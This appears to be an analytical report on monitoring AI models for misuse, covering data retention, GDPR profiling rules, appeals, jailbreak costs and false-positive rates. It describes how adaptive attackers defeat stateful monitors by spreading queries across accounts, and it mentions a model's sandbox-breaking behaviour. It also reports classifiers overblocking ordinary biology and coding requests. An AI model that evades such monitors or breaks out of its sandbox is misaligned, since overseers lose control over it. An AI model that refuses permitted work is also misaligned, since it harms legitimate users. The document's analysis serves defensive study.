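The Anthropic column describes the fully private version, since customers choose separately whether to use their own storage, their own encryption keys and fully automated review. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that each flag produces a "Safety Case", which contains no prompts or answers. The customer's security team therefore has to look up the conversations in its own logs. The monitoring also covers agents that exceed their instructions, for instance by breaking into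 an internal database.

Customer review has an advantage when the customer is the victim. A bank's security team can ask an employee whether they made a strange request, and can find out whether the bank authorised a test. But Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that the bank must now staff the alert queue itself. An analyst quoted in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026) argues that zero retention moves the burden of investigation to the customer.

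Alerting the customer works much less well if the customer is the attacker. A front company won't investigate an alert about its own hacking. OpenAI therefore also receives the category and severity of the suspected misuse, which it can use to decide whether to act. Anthropic's announcement emphasises that flags go directly to customers, but doesn't similarly explain what Anthropic learns or when it would close an account. Limiting the system to eligible organisations should help if Anthropic checks them well.

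Separate storage may also make distributed misuse harder to find. Anthropic wanted the logs so it could connect activity across accounts. If an attacker uses stolen keys from five companies, each company's logs contain only part of the attack. A monitor could combine limited signals from all five, but Anthropic hasn't said whether its system does so. Where Amazon or Google runs the safeguards, the data stays in that provider's environment, so an attack that uses both would leave part of the evidence with each.

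The promise that no employee can read the data also has limits. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* points out that the provider's software still has to unlock the conversations to scan them. At the time of that comparison, around the start of September, neither company had published an independent audit or its precise criteria for flagging, so customers had to trust that the software would send back only what the companies described.

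Keeping no copy protects against some risks. In The New York Times's copyright case, a court ordered OpenAI to preserve chat logs it would normally have deleted. OpenAI said customers with zero data retention were unaffected because it never had their data. Neither company has addressed whether a court could demand logs held on a customer's servers in a case against the AI company.

### What data-protection law requires

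The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines profiling as automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as reliability or behaviour. A risk score for one person's account would normally qualify. The law permits profiling if a company has a legal basis for it, which can include a legitimate interest in preventing fraud or protecting a service. The company must tell people about the profiling, collect only the data it needs, and keep that data no longer than necessary.

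The GDPR doesn't set a maximum number of days, so a 30-day retention rule isn't automatically unlawful. The regulation protects information about people, not trade secrets as such, so CX Today's suggestion that storing proprietary data breaks it is too broad. A law firm may still have to refuse retention because of its duty of confidentiality or its client contracts.

Article 22 sets stricter rules for automated decisions. People have the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Where a company relies on a contract or consent, the person can ask for human review, give their side and contest the decision.

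Losing access to a chatbot might not be significant enough for Article 22 to apply, but it more plausibly would be for someone who needs the tool to earn a living. Article 22 protects individuals, so a company can't rely on it when a provider closes its account, although an employee who loses their job over a flag might be able to.

The human reviewer must also have a real influence on the result. An OpenAI employee who sees only a category and a severity level has little basis for disagreeing with the software. A customer's own reviewer has more information but could still accept every flag. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if another company relies heavily on it. By the same reasoning, a provider's flag might count as an automated decision if an employer always acts on it.

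People can also ask for meaningful information about the logic behind an automated decision. In a 2025 case involving Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the court ruled that this includes the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. If a company objects that this would reveal trade secrets, a court or regulator must weigh the company's interest in secrecy against the person's interest in an explanation. AI providers have another reason for secrecy, because a detailed explanation of a flag could help an attacker avoid being flagged again.

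### Reasons, review and appeal

WADA publishes many of its methods despite the same risk. Athletes get a chance to answer the experts before they are charged on passport evidence. Once they are charged, WADA's Code guarantees them a hearing before an independent panel and a decision with reasons. International-level athletes can appeal to the Court of Arbitration for Sport, as Simona Halep did.

Anthropic says it may ban accounts for reasons including repeated violations of its rules. Banned users can appeal through a form, and Anthropic's own Safeguards team investigates. Anthropic can also revoke the access of Cyber Verification Program members at its "sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies. Rejected applicants to the program can reapply after seven days. OpenAI lets customers of Private Safety Processing appeal and share relevant conversations, so they may have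 to give up some privacy to prove their innocence.

Both companies decide appeals against their own penalties. When an employer uses Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, it reviews its employees' flags itself. It understands their work better than the provider does, but it may also want to protect itself.

An AI provider could not give every flagged account the full procedure that athletes receive, because doping cases take months and an attack on a company's network can do damage within hours. But the provider could block or suspend an account first and review the evidence afterwards, as sports authorities can suspend an athlete before the hearing. A user whose request is wrongly refused needs little more than a quick way to report it, whereas a permanent ban would justify written reasons and a reviewer outside the team that made the decision.

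Blind review would be harder to copy. Experts who review athletes' biological passports can judge blood values without knowing whose they are. In security work, the most important evidence may be who the user is and whom they have permission to test, so a reviewer who doesn't know the user's identity could easily mistake an authorised test for an attack.

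## How each defence holds up when attackers adapt, and what that costs

Identity checks and stored logs burden honest customers, so they are worth having only if they also hinder attackers who know about them and try to get round them. Tests of jailbreak defences often leave such attackers out. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that most tests use a fixed list of known attacks. It also reports that when nine defences against leaking secrets faced an attacker that learned from its failures, only filtering the model's answers kept working.

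Results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 show how much the choice of attacker matters. In July 2026, FAR.AI's fixed combinations of techniques produced no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol. Before the launch, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every round of testing, some within hours, according to the security vendor Penligent, which cites OpenAI's safety documentation. OpenAI says it dealt with the specific attacks reported before release, so the two results are consistent. But AISI expected further testing to find similar jailbreaks, which a customer could not have inferred from FAR.AI's result.

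People often adapt better than software, so *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) included a contest in which people competed for $20,000 in prizes by attacking a range of defences and models in 40 challenges.

### What an attacker has to change

After a patch, an attacker has to change the wording but can keep the same request and goal. If the patch is narrow, this takes little time.

Rewording helps attackers much less against a content classifier. They have to ask for something else or disguise the content, and either can make the answer less useful. The disguises that Cunningham and colleagues tested reduced Claude Opus 4's accuracy on difficult science questions by between a third and more than half.

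Profiling forces attackers to work more slowly or through more accounts, and to make it all look like ordinary use. An attacker who slows down to avoid a flag gets less done each day, just as an athlete who takes smaller doses to stay within the biological passport's limits gains less from them. In that case profiling reduces misuse without detecting it, but it does nothing about an attacker who needs only one answer.

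Attackers have a harder problem when they face both a classifier and a profile. Getting past a good classifier usually takes many attempts, and a profile can detect a long run of refused requests. Making fewer attempts lowers the risk of detection but also the chance of success. This is a strong argument for combining the two defences, even if neither is very good.

### The precedent from image classifiers

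Researchers in image recognition have already seen attackers adapt to a monitor with memory. An attacker who can't see inside a classifier typically has to send it a great many queries to find an adversarial example, which is an image with small changes that cause the classifier to mislabel it.

Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, proposed detecting attackers from their sequence of queries. They hypothesised that each image an attacker submitted would closely resemble earlier ones, unlike an ordinary user's images. They trained a neural network to measure this resemblance, and it easily detected the best attacks of the time. They also expected attackers to adapt, and published a general strategy for attacking such defences alongside the defence.

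Their system needed a lot of computing power, and *Blacklight* (2020) points out that they had built it only for small sets of simple images. To save computing, it also cleared its memory each time it detected an attack query. It therefore caught only a small proportion of an attack's queries, and a persistent attacker with several accounts could continue the attack.

Blacklight, whose final version came out in 2022, was a replacement that needed less computation and compared short codes calculated from the images. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023) reports that Blacklight cut the success rate of leading attacks to as low as 0%. But that same year, other researchers adapted their attacks and defeated Blacklight and similar defences.

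*Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) lists several attacks that get past similarity-based defences, and proposes a monitor that also checks how the classifier's answers change over a series of queries. Its designers tested it against attacks built to evade it. This is a better test than using the leading attacks of the day, but it covers only the evasions the designers could think of.

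For images, four years passed between the first proposal and the defeat of its successors. Defences for language models went through a similar cycle within 2026. Sabolić, Basani and colleagues (2026) found in *Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking* that grouping similar queries cut one automated attack's success rate from 77% to 0%. In the same study, adapted attacks reached success rates of up to 100% against a monitor with no account data.

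Such results are a good reason not to rely on similarity alone. They are weaker evidence about profiling, because a profile can also use payment details, verified identities and months of past behaviour, which an attacker can't change as easily as the text of a request. Published tests have not yet shown how well such a profile would work against someone determined to evade it.

Ordinary users rarely send an image classifier hundreds of nearly identical pictures, but thousands of them may ask a chatbot the same question, so a chatbot provider can't treat similarity alone as suspicious. But text also has an advantage for defenders, because a reviewer can often work out what a group of similar requests is for by reading them, whereas slightly altered pictures reveal little about the attacker's purpose.

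### What a jailbreak costs the attacker

Expert time is one measure of the effort an attack takes. UK AISI has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested, but its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, describes a large increase in the effort required. In the report's comparison, a publicly known weakness was enough to break one leading model, but another released six months later required a new jailbreak. The news site The Decoder reports that in a later test of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, one jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request, including multi-step tasks.

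| Model | Type of misuse | Expert time to find a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier of the two models | Biological | 10 minutes |
| Model released six months later | Biological | Over 7 hours |
| GPT-5.5 (2026) | Cyber | 6 hours |
| GPT-5.6 (2026) | Cyber | Hours, for some of the jailbreaks |

The 2026 figures concern a different kind of misuse, so they don't mean that progress has stopped. Companies have put more effort into preventing biological misuse than most other kinds. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) gives about five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content. Six hours for cyberattacks may therefore be a considerable improvement.

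An outsider would probably need longer than these testers. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that government teams received early versions of the company's classifiers, models without safeguards, internal documents and live classifier scores. AISI expects a novice to take far longer than its own experts to develop a similar attack. But once someone posts a finished jailbreak online, others can use it with almost no effort until the provider notices.

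The figures also depend on what counts as a jailbreak. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that a hacker announced a jailbreak shortly after the release of Claude Fable 5, and that Anthropic said it was not a real one. CyberScoop noted that Anthropic had ruled out known universal jailbreaks before the launch but had not specified whether testers had found partial ones. A company will report that jailbreaks take much more effort if it counts only universal ones than if it counts every harmful answer.

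*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (FAR.AI, 2026) estimates how much an attacker using FAR.AI's automated tools would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak. For Grok 4.5, the estimate was $58 for a jailbreak that worked in every field tested and $24 for one that worked for cyberattacks. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, it was less than $300. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that the search would cost more than $14,000.

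That is a ratio of at least 240 to 1 between the strongest and weakest models. The gap is convincing because FAR.AI ran the same attacks on all four. The $14,000 is less convincing as a price because it covers only a low-effort attacker who doesn't learn from the results. For some models, an expert attacker found about ten times as many universal jailbreaks. At an invented rate of $200 an hour, seven hours of an expert's time would cost $1,400, so an attacker who adapts may pay much less than the automated search suggests.

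Neither measure includes what attackers lose when they are banned. In Brown and colleagues' two-month exercise, testers could open new sessions freely and averaged about 86 attacks per user ID. A real attacker whose accounts each lasted no more than about 86 attacks would have needed more than a thousand accounts to match the testers' total.

### What defence costs the provider

Content classifiers used to add significantly to computing costs, but Anthropic's 2026 design probably adds less than 1% to the cost of running the model. A monitor that compares each request with earlier ones costs more, mainly because it has to store them. Brown and colleagues showed that such a monitor need not cause a noticeable delay for most users.

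Storage may cost a provider more in lost customers than in equipment. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz considered Fable 5 obviously the best model available but listed the 30-day retention rule as a drawback. He also complained that the classifiers sent a "sometimes comically" broad range of biology questions to a weaker model. An honest user who is refused can often ask another model, but a firm that can't accept retention has to give up the model altogether.

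Whichever defence a company chooses, it needs skilled people to find weaknesses before attackers do. Anthropic was in daily contact with government testers during critical periods. It restructured its safeguards after one of the universal jailbreaks they found, because patching that one example would have left the underlying weakness in place. So a few hours of an attacker's work can create weeks of work for a defender, although the new design should also stop attacks nobody has tried yet.

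Bounties let a company pay outsiders to do some of this work. Anthropic did this when it tested its prototype classifiers, and after Fable 5 returned, it invited researchers to submit possible cyber jailbreaks through the reporting platform HackerOne. The money is well spent if it brings in a report of a jailbreak that would otherwise have been posted publicly. But a reward that attracts a hobbyist may be small compared with what a criminal group could earn from the same jailbreak.

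Companies have to repeat much of their defence work for each new model. AISI found that a model's capability accounted for less than 10% of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097), and it attributes most of the difference between systems to the effort companies put into their defences. A new model can even be less resistant to jailbreaks than the last one. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI saw jailbreak resistance decline in its November models and adjusted what they refuse in response.

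A profiling system may carry over to a new model more easily, since a customer's identity and payment history stay the same, though their behaviour may change. If the new model can do a day's work without supervision, every customer's pattern of use could change within a week of the launch, and the provider would have to relearn what is normal.

### Whether profiling raises attackers' costs faster

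Suppose that finding a jailbreak takes *Q* queries at a price of *c* each, that the provider bans an account after *k* suspicious queries, and that each new account costs *a*. The attacker then pays:

total cost = *Qc* + (*Q*/*k*) × *a*

The first part is the price of the queries, which the attacker pays even without profiling. The second is the price of replacing banned accounts. The table uses invented figures for an attack that needs 10,000 queries at one cent each, or $100 in all.

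| | Ban after 500 queries | Ban after 50 queries |
|---|---|---|
| Each account costs $1 | $120 | $300 |
| Each account costs $100 | $2,100 | $20,100 |

A monitor that bans accounts ten times faster adds only $180 to the attacker's bill if accounts cost $1 each, but $18,000 if they cost $100 each. The value of a better monitor therefore depends heavily on how hard it is to get another account, which is why identity checks matter so much to profiling even though they don't detect anything themselves.

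Profiling can also slow an attacker down. If an account can send only five suspicious queries a day without being flagged, 10,000 queries would take one account about five and a half years, or 100 accounts 20 days. The delay is useful if the provider is likely to retrain its classifier in the meantime, since the attacker may then have to start again.

The provider's costs, by contrast, grow with its total number of accounts, because it has to monitor all of them. Suppose it has a million accounts, wrongly flags 0.1% of them each month, and spends ten minutes reviewing each one it flags. That makes 1,000 reviews, or about 167 hours of work. At $60 an hour, reviewing these false alarms costs $10,000 a month, whether the service has one attacker or 100.

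If profiling bans each account after 50 queries and there are 100 attackers a month, it adds $20,000 to the attackers' combined costs when accounts cost $1 each. That is twice the $10,000 the provider spends on reviewers. When accounts cost $100 each, profiling adds $2 million, or 200 times the provider's spending on reviewers. With only one attacker and $1 accounts, profiling would cost the provider 50 times as much as it cost the attacker.

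Making accounts more expensive for attackers also costs the provider money. If an identity check costs the provider $1, checking a million users would cost $1 million and drive some of them away. Checking only the 1% who want the riskiest abilities would cost $10,000. On these figures, profiling raises attackers' costs faster than the provider's if the provider combines it with identity checks for a small group, but may not if it profiles everyone with an email address.

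This calculation does not apply to two kinds of attacker. Someone with a finished jailbreak may need 20 queries instead of 10,000, and so would never reach the limit. Someone with stolen credentials pays nothing for an identity. Comparing what each side spends also leaves out the harm an attack could do. A provider might reasonably spend far more than the attacker to stop an attack that could kill people, but would have much less reason to do so to stop spam.

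### Moving to models that nobody monitors

An attacker can also switch from a well-defended model to another. FAR.AI argues that an attacker who is refused will probably try several models, so the safety of all of them depends greatly on the weakest. In July 2026 an attacker could spend more than $14,000 on Claude Fable 5 or $58 on Grok 4.5. Tighter profiling by Anthropic would not have hindered an attacker for whom Grok was good enough.

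The provider of a weak hosted model can improve it, but the developer of an open-weight model can neither patch other people's copies nor profile the people who use them. AISI adds that users can easily remove the model's trained refusals. Davies estimates that open-weight models are about 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones.

How much this matters depends on how far behind those models are. In July 2026, UK AISI found that two leading open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap was six to ten months through most of 2025. If it stays at four to seven months, defences can keep a new cyber ability away from most attackers for roughly that long.

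Attackers also won't pay more to misuse a hosted model than an open-weight alternative would cost them. If an open-weight model can do the job for $500, profiling that raises the cost on a hosted model to $20,000 will drive the attacker to the open-weight model, but so would a cost of $600. Spending more on profiling is worthwhile only for abilities that open-weight models don't yet have, so it makes sense for a provider to concentrate on the newest and most dangerous abilities and relax the restrictions as those abilities become common.

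AISI still sees value in the delay. It describes an "adaptation buffer" between when defenders learn of a dangerous ability and when attackers can easily use it. In cybersecurity, defenders could spend those months using the same model to find and fix flaws. A few months may be enough to update a web browser but not nearly enough to replace the equipment in a power station.

Not every refused attacker leaves for an open-weight model, because running a large one requires hardware and some skill, and the best hosted models are still better. The intruders in Anthropic's September report who used a company's stolen key for three weeks evidently thought a hosted AI service was worth the trouble. Profiling has the best chance of catching attackers like these, who need the strongest models and have to keep coming back.

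While an attacker uses a hosted model, the provider can see what they are working on and may be able to warn the victim, as Anthropic could in the 2025 espionage case. The provider loses this information when a ban drives the attacker away. If it has already blocked the dangerous answers, it might therefore learn more by watching the account for a few days before closing it, although it would risk letting something harmful through.

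The developer of an open-weight model has to act before releasing it. One option is to leave dangerous material out of the training data, so that an attacker has less to unlock. In October 2026, AISI reported that this was effective for open-weight models that work with proteins, with little damage to their other abilities. It added that the protection might not survive further training by someone who has the missing data.

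## False positives and the rarity of real misuse

Nearly all users of a hosted model are harmless, so even a misuse monitor that is rarely wrong about them can raise far more false flags than true ones.

Suppose a monitor checks *N* conversations, and let *b* be the base rate, *r* the recall and *f* the false positive rate. There are *N* × *b* harmful conversations, of which the monitor flags *N* × *b* × *r*. It also flags *N* × (1 − *b*) × *f* of the harmless ones. Precision is the true flags divided by all flags, and *N* cancels out:

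precision = *br* / (*br* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

The same formula can give the ratio of true flags to false ones:

true flags / false flags = [*b* / (1 − *b*)] × [*r* / *f*]

The first bracket depends only on how common misuse is, and the second only on the monitor. If misuse becomes ten times rarer, the monitor needs a false positive rate about ten times lower to keep the same precision. Raising recall helps much less, because recall can't exceed 100%. A monitor that already catches two-thirds of misuse can raise the ratio by at most 50% by catching the rest.

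### Three worked cases

The first case uses the error rates of Brown and colleagues' stateful monitor, which had 65.8% recall and a 1.47% false positive rate. If one conversation in 100,000 is harmful, a million conversations include ten harmful ones, and the monitor flags about seven of them. It also flags about 14,700 harmless ones, so only about one flag in 2,200 is correct.

This is an illustration, not a forecast for that monitor. Brown and colleagues measured recall per attack, and recall per conversation could be quite different. Nobody outside the AI companies knows the true base rate of misuse, and the companies can count only what they find.

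In the second case, a reviewer, who could be a person or a stronger model, checks every flag from the first case and keeps 90% of the true flags and 1% of the false ones. About six true flags and 147 false ones remain, which raises precision to about 4%. The table shows how both results change with the base rate.

| Share of conversations that are harmful | Precision of the monitor alone | Precision after review |
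|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 31% | 98% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4.3% | 80% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.4% | 29% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.04% | 4% |

A second review with the same error rates would leave about five true flags and one or two false ones, a precision of 78%. This assumes the reviewers make independent mistakes. If an authorised security test looks like an attack to the first reviewer, it will probably look like one to the second, who reads the same text. To do better, the second reviewer needs new information, such as confirmation from the customer that the test was authorised. Each review also loses some true flags, so recall falls from 65.8% to 59% after the first review and 53% after the second.

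The third case is anti-doping. If 15% of athletes dope, roughly the lower estimate for endurance runners at the World Championships, then 1,500 of every 10,000 athletes are dopers. If the whole passport procedure has 40% sensitivity and 99.9% specificity, it identifies 600 of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of the 8,500 clean athletes, which is eight or nine people. Precision, the share of flagged athletes who dope, is then about 99%, although 900 dopers go undetected.

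The passport's advantage comes mostly from the higher base rate of doping. If the AI monitor's error rates applied to the athletes, about 89% of its flags would be correct. If the passport's assumed error rates applied to the AI conversations, only 0.4% of its flags would be correct, or about 250 false flags for each true one. The higher base rate lets anti-doping authorities get useful results even from a test that misses most dopers.

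The 99% figure depends on the assumptions. With a false positive rate of 1%, about what one automatic passport flag is designed to have, precision would be 88%. In a sport where only 1% of athletes dope, precision would be 80% even with the lower false positive rate. Both are still far higher than any figure in the bottom row of the table.

### Why anomaly detection struggled in network security

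Security engineers faced this problem long before AI companies did. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) begins with a medical example. A test is right for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people, and one person in 10,000 has the disease. Someone who tests positive has about a 1% chance of being ill. People tend to guess a much higher figure because they overlook how rare the disease is, a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy.

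Axelsson then imagined a small computer network that logs 100,000 events a day, two of which are intrusions. A detector that caught every intrusion and had a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000 would raise about one false alarm a day, so two-thirds of its alarms would be real. If it caught a more realistic 70% of intrusions, 58% of its alarms would be real. At a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000, even a detector that caught every intrusion would raise about 100 false alarms a day and two real ones.

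One security officer might have time to check 102 alarms a day, but Axelsson doubted that anyone would keep checking them carefully. Research on operators in power stations and factories suggested that most people lose faith in an alarm when half its warnings are false. In the second case above, 96% of the flags that remain after review are false. An AI provider that sends those flags to human reviewers therefore also needs to check the reviewers, perhaps by adding some staged attacks and counting how many they catch.

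Axelsson compared the required false positive rate of 1 in 100,000 with published test results. The best signature detectors came close to it, but the anomaly detectors' rates were at least ten times too high. The evidence was limited, since the anomaly results came from a single 1993 study, and Axelsson accepted that it did not prove the goal unreachable. The signature detectors also caught far fewer attacks of kinds they had not seen before, a problem that better false positive rates would not fix.

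A decade later, Sommer and Paxson (2010), in *Outside the Closed World*, asked why network operators still rarely used anomaly detectors based on machine learning, despite extensive research. Machine learning is good at recognising things similar to its training examples, but an anomaly detector has to recognise attacks unlike any it has seen, and its examples of normal traffic can never cover everything normal. Network traffic also varies so much that unusual events happen constantly without any attack.

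They added that mistakes are more serious in security than in most uses of machine learning. A customer can ignore a bad book recommendation, but a false alarm takes up an analyst's time and a missed attack can do serious damage. An anomaly detector also typically reports only that something is unusual, so the analyst has to work out what happened and whether it matters.

The last of these problems is easier for AI providers, since a reviewer can read a flagged conversation and often see what the user wanted. Variety is a harder problem for them, because people use a chatbot for tax returns, poetry and firewall settings, sometimes on the same afternoon, which makes it difficult to build a useful picture of normal behaviour. Sommer and Paxson recommended giving a detector a narrow, well-defined task. For an AI provider, that might mean looking for stolen access keys rather than any unusual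 activity.

### Test results that hide the problem

Researchers still test detectors on data in which attacks are common. *Peak + Accumulation* (2026) describes a detector for attacks that unfold over several turns, and reports that it caught 534 of 588 attacks and wrongly flagged 121 of 10,066 harmless conversations. The paper presents these results (90.8% recall, a 1.20% false positive rate and 81.5% precision) as evidence that the detector is ready for production use.

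But attacks made up 5.5% of the test, or about one conversation in 18. If one conversation in 1,000 were an attack, the same detector would have a precision of about 7%. At one in 100,000, its precision would be below 0.1%. The recall and false positive rate are useful results, but the reported precision applies only to a service where attacks are as common as they were in the test.

Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, found the same fault in a neighbouring field. They examined eleven evaluations of detectors for AI agents that have been hijacked, for instance by instructions hidden in a web page, or are behaving abnormally. Where the test data mixed attacks with harmless cases, attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the samples. None of the eleven evaluations varied this share.

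Abbasi and colleagues then tested their own detectors. One had an AUC of 0.879, but when 2% of sessions were attacks, its precision was only 7.6%, or 12.2 false alerts for every true one. Precision ranged from 3.9% to 11.7% depending on what share of the harmless sessions were designed to resemble attacks.

None of the detectors trained on one benchmark could rank the sessions in another better than chance. A provider therefore can't assume that a false positive rate from a published test will hold for its own customers. It has to measure the rate on its own traffic, and measure it again when its customers or their tools change.

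### How repeated checks add up

A false positive rate of 1.47% per conversation can sound tolerable to someone who has only a few conversations. Regular users have many. If errors are independent, the chance that a harmless user gets at least one flag in *n* conversations is:

1 − (1 − 0.0147)^*n*

| Conversations | Harmless users flagged at least once |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5% |
| 10 | 14% |
| 50 | 52% |
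| 100 | 77% |

To keep the chance of at least one false positive in 100 conversations at 1%, the monitor would need a false positive rate of about 0.01% per conversation, nearly 150 times lower.

Banning people after one such flag would be wrong. A profile can help by counting each account's flags over time. In a hypothetical service, 10,000 accounts have 100 conversations each, a million in all, and one attacker has all ten of the harmful conversations. If the provider investigates only accounts with at least five flags, it has about a 97% chance of finding the attacker, but it would also investigate about 164 harmless accounts. The precision is still only 0.6%, though that is 13 times higher than if the provider acted on each flag separately.

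Axelsson similarly noted that intruders who use a stolen identity may leave traces in far more than the ten records per intrusion that he assumed. His calculation might therefore understate how well anomaly detectors that look for such intruders perform. The gain from counting flags disappears if the attacker spreads the ten conversations over ten unlinked accounts.

The gain also depends on errors being independent, but real errors tend to fall on the same people. In an extreme case, the monitor might flag every conversation of 147 users in 10,000 and none of anyone else's. Its false positive rate would still be 1.47%. Far fewer users would ever be flagged, but those 147 would have 100 flags each, and a profile based on flag counts would rank them as the most dangerous users of the service. Many of them might be penetration testers, who break into systems with the owner's permission.

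A profile can also help such a user. In the help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, Anthropic says it is trying to reduce false positives partly by "factoring in a range of account trust signals". If a provider knows that an account belongs to an established testing firm, a request for an exploit is weaker evidence of an attack. This may be one of the better uses of profiling, because it needs no new flags. But a thief who steals the firm's access key also benefits from its good record.

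### Fable 5's false positives

Claude Fable 5 is a rare public example of false positives in a widely used product. At launch in June 2026, its classifiers passed requests to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, in fewer than 5% of sessions.

That figure is not a false positive rate, since it includes requests that Anthropic had good reason to block. But if real misuse is anywhere near as rare as in the first case, nearly all of the affected users were harmless. Regular users would also have triggered the safeguards often. If 4% of sessions were switched to the weaker model and sessions were independent, 98% of users would be switched at least once in 100 sessions.

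The switches clustered in certain subjects. The outside test *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* gave the model 120 multiple-choice questions from a standard academic benchmark, 15 from each of eight subjects.

| Subject | Questions blocked, out of 15 |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 |
| Virology | 11 |
| College chemistry | 9 |
| College medicine | 8 |
| Computer security | 0 |
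| High-school mathematics | 0 |
| Philosophy | 0 |
| Econometrics | 0 |

Opus 4.8 answered all 120 questions. One of the blocked biology questions was about natural selection in giraffes. The samples are small, so zero blocks out of 15 is compatible with a true rate as high as 18%, and the results describe the classifiers only at the time of testing. Even so, a classifier that blocks more high-school biology than virology is reacting to a question's subject rather than how dangerous it is.

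The zero for computer security did not match the experience of people who work in the field. Valentina Palmiotti, a security researcher at IBM, complained that Fable rejected anything "tangentially cyber related", even reading a blog post, according to TechCrunch's *Cybersecurity researchers aren’t happy about the guardrails on Anthropic’s Fable* (2026). Matt Suiche, another security veteran, said that Fable treated a request for secure code as security work rather than good programming. He thought the classifier was reacting to keywords but found its strictness understandable, according to Сизов's *Дослідники з кібербезпеки незадоволені обмеженнями у Fable від Anthropic* (2026). Both the zero and these complaints may be accurate, because exam questions and practical work are different tests.

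The classifier Anthropic added after the June suspension raised more false alarms in ordinary coding. it-daily's *False Positives* describes developers whose requests to find unused lines of code went to the weaker model. C, C++ and Rust programmers seemed to be most affected, and words such as "unsafe" and "hook" could set off the classifier. "Unsafe" is a keyword in Rust, so programmers can't simply avoid it.

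Content the user never typed can also cause a switch. On Claude Opus 5 and 5.5, the classifiers also scan files, web search results and the model's stored memory. Someone who asks for a summary of a folder might be flagged for a document a colleague put there. A profile that added this flag to the user's record would wrongly attribute the colleague's document to the user.

### Fewer blocks after August

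Anthropic blocked almost all biology at launch because it had not yet built a classifier that could reliably separate dangerous work from harmless work. It judged that the alternative was to delay the whole model by weeks or months. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains why the two are hard to separate. Scientists who make live vaccines have to grow the germ they want to protect people against, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on toxic parts of snake venom.

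In August, with advice from experts inside and outside the company, Anthropic rewrote the rules for what the biology classifier should block and retrained the classifier. In the company's tests, biology questions then caused about 85% fewer switches to a weaker model. Users could ask about lab results, symptoms and coursework with much less trouble. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model, by then Opus 5, so Fable 5 remained unusable for professional biology research and drug development.

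An 85% cut means that Anthropic later decided it could do without at least 85% of the earlier switches. This is encouraging because it suggests that providers can remove many false positives by describing harmless work more carefully. It also means that users in the first months had to put up with the errors of a classifier that was far from finished. Anthropic checked that the new version still generally caught harmful and dual-use research, but it did not publish how much recall had changed, and a classifier can always reduce false positives by blocking less of everything.

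The trend continued in November. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that Claude Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing, including about 60% fewer in cybersecurity and 40% fewer in biology. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before, which, if true, means that most of the earlier blocks added no security.

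### Matching the response to the evidence

Providers can tolerate many more false flags if each one does little harm. Let *D* be the damage prevented by acting against a real attacker, and *C* the cost to a harmless user of the same action. Acting on a flag does more good than harm on average when:

precision × *D* > (1 − precision) × *C*

*D* / *C* must be greater than the ratio of false flags to true flags. In the first case that ratio was about 2,200, so the action would have to prevent at least 2,200 times as much damage per true flag as it does to one harmless user. The ratio falls to about 25 after one review and about 0.3 after two.

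A weak flag can justify a short delay while a second model reads the conversation, because the delay barely affects the user. A ban that makes someone lose a week's work needs stronger evidence. The table sets out a scale of responses based on this principle.

| Response | Cost to a harmless user | Evidence that could justify it |
|---|---|---|
| Closer review | Some privacy, perhaps a short delay | One weak flag |
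| Fallback to a weaker model | A worse answer | One flag from a content classifier |
| Refusal | No answer | A request that clearly falls in a forbidden category |
| Suspension | Loss of the service, perhaps of income | Several independent signs, checked by a person |
| Referral to police | An investigation, perhaps a search or arrest | Specific evidence of a serious crime, checked by a person |

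A provider's response should depend on the potential damage as well as the strength of the evidence. A provider might refuse a request that has a 1% chance of helping someone make a biological weapon, but should probably allow one that has a 1% chance of helping someone send spam. That reasoning works for refusals, which harmless users can usually tolerate. It is much more dangerous for referrals to the police, because if the imagined crime were bad enough, almost any suspicion would justify a report. Even at a precision of 78%, more than one in five of the people reported would be innocent.

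A correct flag can also lead to the wrong person. If a thief uses a company's access key to attack a hospital, the conversation is correctly flagged as harmful, but the account holder is a victim. Cancelling the key is the right response, and reporting the account holder as a suspect would be a serious mistake that precision, as usually measured, does not count.

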